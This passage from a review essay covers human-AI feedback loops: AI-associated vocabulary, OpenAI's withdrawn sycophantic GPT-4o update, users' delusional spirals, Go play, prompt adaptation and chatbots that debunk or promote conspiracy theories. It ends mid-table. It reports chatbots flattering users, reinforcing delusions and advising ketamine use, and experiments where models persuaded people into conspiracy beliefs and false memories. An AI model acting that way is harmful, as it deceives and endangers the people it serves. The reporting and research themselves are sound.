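People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Checking this requires people's answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample from crowdworkers but discarded it because they suspected that most of the answers were AI-generated. If such answers are common, researchers will find it increasingly hard to tell how varied people's own ideas are. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* did include human answers and found that one model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, but that doesn't show how far different models converge.

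Another measure suggests that models overlap but remain distinguishable. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers from a pool of 1,250 and found that they typically came from about 8 of the 25 models. The number would be 1 if each model's answers resembled only one another, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. In terms of the mathematical models of the loop, today's chatbots therefore fall between one shared adviser and 25 independent ones.

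The cause is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and training on other models' output as possibilities, but did not test either. Both could occur without any change in people.

Some of the repetition is easy to reduce. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* also describes such adjustments as part of the solution, but Jiang and colleagues still want developers to train models for variety so that users don't have to ask for it.

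### AI-associated words in published writing

Changes in published writing are much larger than anything the chat logs show. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) counted how often 379 words that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release, such as "delves" and "potential", appeared in 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025.

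They first used a word's trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how common it would later have been without AI. For December 2025, for example, they predicted that 33% of abstracts would contain the word "these", but 50% did. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word. If AI help was equally common in abstracts that would and would not have contained the word anyway, at least 17/67, or 25%, of all abstracts had AI help. Combining many words raises this minimum, because almost every AI-edited text contains at least one of them. In simulations, the combined estimate came within 2 percentage points of the true share.

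| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89% includes papers in which AI edited only a short passage, so it is not the share of text that AI wrote. It also depends on a prediction from trends up to 2022, and that prediction becomes less reliable every year.

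Word counts can't directly distinguish text a model edited from words scientists have adopted themselves. Direct editing probably explains most of this rise. Writing habits rarely change so fast, and in a survey from mid-2025 that Holzwarth and colleagues cite, over 70% of researchers said they used AI to help them write. In passages of equal length, the estimated share was about twice as high in discussion sections (68%) as in methods sections (32%). Someone whose own vocabulary had changed would probably use the new words more evenly, though habits can differ between sections.

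The use of these words also converged across countries. Before 2023, they were much rarer in papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers than in papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 they were almost as common, because authors in the first group used AI far more (an estimated 72% compared with 37%). AI probably helped many of them write clearer English, and more uniform wording doesn't imply that their findings or arguments became more alike.

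Other counts are lower, partly because of their methods. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that AI influenced 15.3% of civil and environmental engineering abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. Those figures come from the simple gap between expected and actual word use, a method that would give 17% instead of 25% in the example above. Engineers may also use AI less than biomedical researchers do, but the two estimates aren't comparable enough to tell.

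News writing has changed less. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. Words that AI models favour became 15.1% more common on average, while similar words that they don't favour became 4.5% less common. The rise in English was 25.5%. The favoured words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8. All 34 changes were statistically significant, including the 8 falls, so significance alone is weak evidence that AI caused a change. The pandemic also dominated news in the earlier period, so a change of subject could explain some of the difference in vocabulary.

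A decline in AI-associated words such as "delve" would not mean that scientists had stopped using AI. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall, 2026) examined 80 terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. It found that AI-associated terms generally became more common until 2024, then some declined in 2025 while others kept rising. Newer models may use different words, and some authors now avoid words that readers associate with AI. The estimates of AI-assisted writing in biomedical papers continued to rise through December 2025.

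### Changes in speech

Speech is better evidence that people have changed their own usage, because nobody can paste text into a spontaneous conversation. To study recorded speech, Yakura and colleagues first had ChatGPT edit millions of pages of emails, essays and articles to find the words it uses disproportionately often, according to Scientific American. They then looked for those words in about 771,000 podcast episodes and 360,000 YouTube videos, according to Worldcrunch.

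*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that "delve" became more common in both podcasts and talks than the researchers estimated it would have been without ChatGPT. They based the estimate for each word on a comparison series that had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. For the talks, a gap that large would occur only about 1 time in 100 if ChatGPT had made no difference (*p* = 0.010). The podcasts are the stricter test, because the talks came from the channels of research institutions and some speakers may have read from a script that AI had edited.

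Fortune (2025) reported that academic YouTubers used words favoured by chatbots up to 51% more. That figure is a maximum, and a similar rise in a rare word can be too small for listeners to notice, such as an increase from two uses per million words to three.

Small counts are a general problem in this kind of research. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) describes a comparison of 34 AI-associated words in unscripted podcasts from before and after 2022. Most of the words are formal, and some never occurred in the recordings. To keep the calculations stable, the researchers added 0.5 to every count. With samples of equal size, a word that occurred zero times before 2022 and twice afterwards would then appear to have become five times as common, though one speaker might account for both uses.

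Even a reliable rise in a word's use wouldn't show that speakers learned it directly from a chatbot. They could have picked it up from AI-edited papers, emails and news, or from one another. These routes are all part of the feedback loop, but they work at different speeds, and the indirect ones also reach people who never use AI. The rise may also reflect changes since 2022 in who makes podcasts and what they discuss.

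It is uncertain whether the change in speech has continued. Researchers could learn more by tracking how often people say a word that newer models use less often. If people kept saying it for years, it would have become part of their own vocabulary. If they dropped it soon after the models did, their speech would still be following the models, and later changes in the models' wording would probably spread to speech too.

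## Case reports of a withdrawn ChatGPT update and of delusional spirals

Case reports can help explain why one model began to behave badly or how one user came to believe something false. Chat logs and word counts cover huge numbers of people but reveal little about either. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. That year, some ChatGPT users became convinced that they had made world-changing discoveries or that the chatbot was alive.

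### How the April 2025 update reached users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, for such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

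As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the new signals score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. Each change moves 12% of the total weight from the main signal to the new ones. After one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.88 × 0.3 − 0.12 × 0.6, or about 0.19 points. After three, the main signal has 64% of the weight and the flattering answer leads by about 0.02 points. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although no single change would have done so on its own.

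It is uncertain how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI says they probably amplified it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users liked. Their New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Neither account describes a test that removed the ratings and kept the other changes.

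OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

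OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

Praise may be pleasant at first but tiresome when repeated, which could explain why the trial users liked the update and the public did not. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Alternatively, the people who complained in public may have been unlike most users.

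### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user ratings look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction in training, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes to its models.

The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and this was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

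Users' impressions do not reliably show when the flattery began. One Reddit user quoted by Noshin and colleagues remembered the April release as objective and thought ChatGPT had become too agreeable only after May.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. By October, the head of ChatGPT was warning employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, so the incentive that had favoured the April update evidently remained.

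### Attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then brought the model back after users protested. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts on X.

Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 36.7% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 30.6% cited its style or the quality of its answers, and 28.2% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Accounts posted about ten times on average, so these are shares of posts, not people. People who didn't mind losing GPT-4o had little reason to use the hashtag, so the sample can't show how common attachment was among GPT-4o users.

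A smaller study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found signs of attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27%. In 93 of these, users also said they depended on the model for practical purposes. The paper describes people who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and who saw their protest as a rational response to losing that effort. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) instead interprets the protest as grief over a broken attachment.

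Both explanations probably apply, often to the same person. In Wu's data, 63% of the posts that cited personalised help or a history of working together also cited trust or the relationship. But the posts don't show that flattery created the attachment. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, so familiarity alone could explain much of it.

GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented case of users influencing an AI system. Their ratings went into its training, their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the April update, and their protests later led OpenAI to bring back a model it had removed. There is much less evidence of the system's influence on users. The accounts of the April update include no measurements of users' beliefs before and after those five days. They also don't show that people changed by the flattery then gave ratings that made a later model more flattering, which a self-reinforcing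 feedback loop would require.

### How one false belief grew and collapsed

Delusional spirals are more evidence of how a chatbot can influence its user. KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto who had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for everyday questions, such as whether a pie would harm his dog.

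In May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi, and the conversation turned to the nature of mathematics and reality. ChatGPT wrote that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks objected that he hadn't graduated from high school, it replied that this was probably why it took someone with his unique perspective.

ChatGPT then told Brooks that his mathematics could break encryption. He came to believe that he had found a message from aliens, and that the mathematics had made ChatGPT sentient and freed it from its rules. On the chatbot's advice, he contacted government authorities in the United States and Canada to warn them, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

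Brooks brought ChatGPT questions and then his growing belief. The chatbot turned these into larger claims, and he then built on those claims. His doubts didn't stop this because the chatbot answered them with more praise.

When Brooks expressed doubt, ChatGPT contradicted him and defended the flattering story the two had already developed. The sycophantic bot in the mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues would have agreed with his doubt. ChatGPT seems to have responded to the conversation as a whole more than to his latest message.

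Chandra and colleagues note that, according to the chat transcripts, Brooks eventually suspected that the chatbot was sycophantic. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Both men continued to spiral despite their suspicions.

Brooks and another user, James, both came to doubt their beliefs because of something outside their conversations with ChatGPT. Brooks became less certain when none of the authorities responded. He then took the claims to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which had played no part in developing the story and eventually told him that they weren't possible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it said that none of it was real. James, who had spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, recognised his own experience when he read about Brooks in the New York Times.

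The withdrawn update can't have started Brooks's spiral, which began after OpenAI had rolled the update back. Altman and other company leaders had also received emails in March, before the update, from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. If sycophancy contributed to these cases, it was GPT-4o's more general sycophancy, not the extreme version of late April.

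### Counts, transcripts and company estimates

The best-known collection of cases belongs to the Human Line Project, a support group. Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* reports that Etienne Brisson founded it in Quebec in March 2025 after a relative's breakdown. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases from the project. Later figures are higher, but they measure different things. The Logic reports that the project has helped 357 people, The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* gives about 400 members, and Audience Intelligence attributes a count of 414 documented cases to a BBC investigation.

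None of these reports mentions an outside body that checks the cases. The project vets who can join its group meetings, and it hired Brooks as its first employee. It isn't a neutral source on how common such experiences are, though that is no reason to doubt his story. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Some of the nearly 50 may also be in the project's count.

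Transcripts are better evidence than memories because they preserve what each side wrote and in what order. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The Logic describes a Stanford study of 19 cases, 12 of them from the Human Line Project. Research on people who have already come to harm can show how a chatbot responded during a spiral, but not how often similar replies have no lasting effect.

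After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill. People with psychosis or mania also use chatbots, and some would show signs of illness in any long conversation. Some users may hide their symptoms, and others may write fiction that resembles symptoms. The sample also dates from after OpenAI introduced a less validating model, so it doesn't show how common such signs were in the spring of 2025. The figures can't be compared directly with the Claude study's finding of a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 1 conversation in 1,300, because that study counted conversations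 and one person can have hundreds of them.

### Cause, amplifier or theme

A chatbot might cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might instead worsen an existing illness, or merely provide the theme of a delusion that would have developed anyway.

Cases like those of Brooks and Torres, neither of whom had a known history of mental illness, are the main support for the first reading. But people can be vulnerable without a diagnosis. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

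Other possible causes are often present. *You're Not Crazy*, a clinical case report, describes a woman whose first psychosis developed during intense chatbot use. It returned three months later, after she had stopped taking antipsychotic medication and restarted prescription stimulants while still using chatbots heavily. Any of these could have contributed to the relapse. Torres increased his intake of ketamine, which can distort perception, but he did so on the chatbot's advice. If the ketamine made him worse, that was part of the harm the chatbot did.

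The second reading has broader support. tportal's *AI chatbotovi pod povećalom* summarises a Lancet Psychiatry review in which Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, examined 20 press reports. He concludes that chatbots may validate or amplify delusional and grandiose ideas, especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis, but that it is unclear whether they can cause psychosis in people who aren't. A case in a roundup by Transformer shows how hard it can be to tell whether a chatbot amplified a illness or caused it. A man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia had reportedly been free of trouble until he fell in love with an AI persona, which he later believed OpenAI had killed.

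In favour of the third reading, Morrin points out that people had delusions about technology even before the Industrial Revolution. But a chatbot replies, and Dominic Oliver, a researcher at Oxford, warns that this could make symptoms worsen faster. The way Brooks recovered also counts against this reading in his case. If his delusion would have arisen anyway, it is surprising that silence from the authorities and being contradicted by a second chatbot were enough to end it.

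Some spirals may not be psychosis. Morrin prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis" because the cases so far provide no evidence of other key symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or disorganised thinking. Amplification is the best-supported explanation, particularly because randomised trials have found that some sycophantic chatbots make people more confident, but the explanation could differ between people.

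### Why collected cases can't give a rate

Calculating the rate of delusional spirals requires the number of people affected and the number who could have been. The Human Line Project counts only people who recognised what had happened to them, heard of the project and contacted it. People who are still convinced of their discovery have no reason to contact it. The number of cases can also rise because a newspaper article publicises the project, even if spirals are becoming less common.

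Estimating the chatbot's effect also requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year whether or not they use a chatbot. Among 800 million users, that would be 160,000 people a year, many of whom would probably mention their new beliefs to ChatGPT. A collection of 414 cases is tiny by comparison, and is compatible with chatbots having caused none of them or having caused many thousands that nobody has recorded.

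Comparing heavy and light users wouldn't solve this. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, reports that a recent paper links extensive chatbot use to severe outcomes, but the illness may have come first, as with loneliness. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, describes this difficulty and blames company secrecy for much of the lack of knowledge. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania before and after each model change, measured the same way each time.

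## Tasks with a checkable answer, where both sides can be scored

Board games, picture-copying tasks and questions of fact have checkable answers, so researchers can see whether people got better or worse as they adapted to a system. The laboratory experiments by Glickman and Sharot and by Brinkmann and colleagues showed that people can learn to be more accurate or to use a better strategy from a machine. Professional Go provides a much longer record from outside the laboratory.

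### Go after superhuman programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. To measure progress, they had a superhuman program estimate the chance of winning after each player's actual move and after the move the program would have made. If the player's move gave a 51% chance of winning and the program's gave 54%, the player's move was 3 percentage points worse. They couldn't measure progress by counting wins, because every game between two people has a winner however well they play.

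Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. The players also made previously unseen moves more often, and such moves became associated with higher-quality decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that this caused the improvement.

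Two datasets of professional Go games show where players copied the programs. According to *PGD* (2022), the share of human moves that matched a program's choice rose sharply after 2016, mostly in the first 50 moves, and players' average loss per move fell. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) reports the same pattern, but the two datasets probably contain many of the same games. *PAGE* also shows that professionals had become younger over the decades, but this change was well under way before AlphaGo, so it can't easily explain a sudden improvement after 2016.

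A Go program does the scoring, so a player can score well by memorising a program's opening without understanding it. Memorising still improves play, since the programs beat every professional, but it may not help in unfamiliar positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) provides some evidence of a change beyond memorised openings. Since AI arrived, professionals have sustained positions in which different parts of the board depend more strongly on one another, much as the programs do. This finding describes their style of play and doesn't directly measure its quality.

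It is less clear whether play has become more uniform. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* cites earlier work that links AI in board games both to greater novelty and to convergence on fewer patterns. These findings can both be true. Suppose players used to choose among ten openings and followed each for 30 moves before trying anything new. If they now all use the same opening but try something new after 15 moves, they play more new moves and fewer openings.

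Youngblood and colleagues cite a long record in which openings were already converging before AI. In online chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players who had received more AI feedback used a less diverse set of openings as a group. This doesn't by itself show that the feedback narrowed their play, because players who seek more feedback may already prefer standard openings.

### How much users contribute to a better model's results

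People also adapt to a system by changing what they ask of it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters. In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target picture by writing at least ten prompts for an image generator, and the best-performing fifth received a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which.

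The score was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the generated picture and the target. Similarity measured accuracy here because everyone had a picture to match. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average, or about 0.19 standard deviations, and wrote 24% longer prompts.

Jahani and colleagues then ran each group's prompts on both models. The table shows the gain over DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

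| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | – | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

Giving the old prompts to the new model produced 51% of the total gain. Jahani and colleagues attribute the rest to users who adapted their prompts. But the split depends on which change comes first. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020 on the old model, and the upgrade then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Much of the gain therefore requires both changes, because the longer prompts help only when a model can follow them. The gain from new prompts on DALL-E 3 is also estimated imprecisely. Judging by the *p*-value of 0.024, it could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.015.

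The paper includes a simple model of why users would put more effort into prompts for a better system. Quality is 1 − e^(−θ*sx*), where θ is the system's capability, *s* the user's skill and *x* the user's effort, and each unit of effort reduces the net benefit by *k*. The best effort is then ln(θ*s*/*k*) / (θ*s*). Jahani and colleagues state that this effort rises with θ, which is true only while θ*s* is less than about 2.7 times *k*. With *k* = 0.01, doubling θ*s* from 0.5 to 1 lowers the best effort from 7.8 to 4.6, because the result is already nearly perfect. A better system might therefore lead people to try harder on difficult tasks and less hard on easy ones.

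A third group used DALL-E 3, but GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. Their advantage over DALL-E 2 users was only 0.0069, which is 58% smaller than the advantage without rewriting. The rewriting interfered with what users were learning to do, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning of their prompts. Such changes might improve a picture in general but not its likeness to a particular target.

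None of the image generators learned from the participants, so the study could show only how people adapt to the AI. It also lasted less than half an hour per person. Jahani and colleagues warn that people who tune their prompts closely to one version may find it harder to adapt to the next.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Beliefs about facts are harder to score than Go moves, but evidence can still show that a claim is almost certainly false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds by countering those reasons. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversation averaged 8.4 minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic.

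In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The average effect was large, but most people still leaned towards the theory afterwards.

Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after 2 months, and found no significant return of the belief. Even if everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief, an effect of 12.7 points would have remained. This is much better evidence that the effect lasts than is available from most belief trials, but the second experiment did not include these follow-ups.

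These figures come from the paper's original version, which later needed a correction. In 2026, Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in Science, that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months.

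The strongest reassurance comes from Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist outside the original team, who told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

Related experiments have tested why the dialogues work. *Just the facts* varied features of the conversation across eight groups totaling 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes a study in which the effect didn't depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. The arguments therefore seem to matter more than the source's label. The label mattered a lot in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, but people there saw only an answer, with no reasons to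 evaluate.

The effect appears to be smaller when little evidence is available. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 participants who held a conspiratorial belief about either the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The team included some of the original researchers. Conversations with the chatbot soon after the events reduced belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat. The chatbot was still roughly five to seven times as effective as a fact sheet.

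After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from the public. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive, so it is unclear whether one conversation protects people against later theories.

### The same method in reverse

Chatbots can create false beliefs as well as correct them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory.

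With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.9 points when the chatbot argued against it. A version without safety training had similar effects. Telling the standard model to use only accurate arguments greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, but that instruction wouldn't stop someone who wanted to mislead people. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a chatbot could also mislead its user by choosing which true facts to present.

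The average effects were about equal, but arguments against a theory were more likely to produce large changes in belief, at least for the version without safety training. When that version argued against a theory, belief fell by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 8% whose belief rose by that much when it argued in favour.

Right after the misleading conversations, participants learned that the AI had deceived them, and another chatbot corrected its false claims. In the experiment without safety training, this left belief 5.8 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, people may never receive a correction, and nobody tested how long the false belief would have lasted without one.

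Compared with participants who talked to the debunking chatbot, those who talked to the misleading one rated their chatbot's arguments as stronger and its tone as more collaborative, and they came away with more trust in AI. The two groups rated their chatbots as about equally unbiased. Training on such ratings could therefore reinforce false beliefs, as could training on the thumbs-up ratings of Claude conversations. But the misleading chatbot had an easier task, because it supported a theory that people already found partly credible.

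Misleading chatbots can also change what people remember reading. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию* describes an experiment in which 180 people read a news article and later answered questions about it. Those who discussed the article with a chatbot that introduced false details had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. People who read an AI summary containing false details did not differ clearly from the control group, but with 36 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect of the summaries.

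### When better individuals make a worse group

A person can become more accurate by copying an AI and still contribute less to a group. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a 2021 study by Fügener, Grahl, Gupta and Ketter as evidence that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode people's unique knowledge, meaning knowledge the AI lacks. People need that knowledge to correct the AI's mistakes.

This can hurt a group that decides by voting. Suppose each person working alone answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 80% correctly, and all of them make their mistakes independently. Each person copies the AI on a random share of questions and uses their own judgement on the rest. The group then takes the majority answer.

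| Share of answers copied | Each person correct | Majority of 5 correct | Majority of 11 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 72% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 75% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| All | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

When everyone copies all of the AI's answers, each person's accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, but the accuracy of the group of 11 falls by 12. Without copying, people who got a question right usually outvote those who got it wrong. With copying, everyone is wrong on the same fifth of the questions, so voting can't correct those mistakes.

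A little copying helps the group of five because it gains more from the AI's accuracy than it loses in independence. The larger group has more independence to lose, so even 20% copying makes it slightly worse. A survey that measured only individual accuracy would show steady improvement in both groups.

The group can also use the AI while keeping its members' answers independent. If ten people answer before seeing the AI's answer and the AI gets one vote, the majority is right 93.2% of the time. That is better than 11 people without AI and much better than 11 people who copy the AI.

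Real people don't make fully independent mistakes, since they read the same books and learn from one another, so copying an AI would usually harm a group less than it does here. People could also do better than copy at random if they knew when the AI was more reliable than they were. But Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which people were poor at deciding what to delegate to an AI because they misjudged their own knowledge.

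### Trials that score the person and the system separately

The voting example shows why a combined score isn't enough. A complete trial would also test the person and the system separately, before and after they had worked together. Suppose a doctor and an AI together improve from 82% to 88% correct over a year. The doctor's accuracy when working alone might have risen from 75% to 80% or fallen to 65%, and the joint score would be the same.

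Hardly any of the research that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed tests whether adaptation on both sides improves joint results over time. They say such a test needs to run repeated sessions with the same partners and, in every session, compare their joint results with those of whichever partner does better alone. It should also track whether people rely on the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

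The closest match in the review is a 2026 study by Te'eni and colleagues, in which people and a program teach each other to classify messages. Classification suits this because each side can be tested alone on the same messages. The review describes the method but doesn't report how much either side improved.

Comparisons at a single point in time are much more common, and their results are discouraging. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. An analysis of 52 clinical studies similarly found that clinicians and AI almost never combined their strengths fully. Results were better when clinicians saw the AI's advice while examining a case rather than after forming their own opinion, and senior clinicians gained almost nothing from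 advice that came afterwards.

The clinical result conflicts with the lesson of the voting example, that people should answer before they see the AI's advice. This may be because advice during an examination can help one clinician decide better, while independent answers are most valuable when someone later combines several of them. A clinic that took a majority vote might therefore need a different procedure from one where a single doctor decides.

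Other studies supply parts of the complete test. Go professionals compete without a program's help, so their game records show how well people played on their own before and after the programs arrived. They don't show people influencing the programs, because the programs became superhuman largely by playing against themselves. In a word-search experiment, Li, Marjieh and colleagues scored people alone, Gemini alone and mixed groups, but did not retest either side alone after the two had worked together.

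## What would make a joint change an improvement

A joint change is a shared improvement if it leaves both the people and the AI system better by a stated standard. The same change can be an improvement by one standard and a decline by another. If a doctor and an AI system both score higher on a test after a year of working together, they have improved at what the test measures, but they may be worse off in other ways, for example if the doctor no longer discusses cases with colleagues.

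### Accuracy

Accuracy is a useful standard for improvement because facts stay the same even when a system changes what people believe or want. If a chatbot persuades all its users that an election is on Tuesday when it is on Thursday, they are wrong even if they are pleased with the answer.

Accuracy can mean being right or making the best use of the available evidence. The learning gap that Acemoglu and colleagues use measures how well a group uses its evidence, and even the best estimate from that evidence may be wrong. Suppose the truth is 0.7 and the members' observations average 0.6. A group that settles on 0.6 has no learning gap but an error of 0.1. A group that gives some members too much weight and settles on 0.65 has a learning gap of 0.05 and an error of 0.05. The second group was lucky, and over many questions the first group's method would produce smaller errors.

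The main objection to using accuracy as the standard is that it doesn't show which questions matter or what people gave up to answer them. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to end a friendship, also have no known answer. A standard for these has to take account of what people want.

### Satisfaction before and after the change

People's preferences can change, and an AI system can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier and her later preferences.

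In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Each one is worth −100 by his original values and +100 by a believer's values. Suppose showing him nothing is worth 0. The table gives the value of showing him three in a row.

| Whose judgement counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
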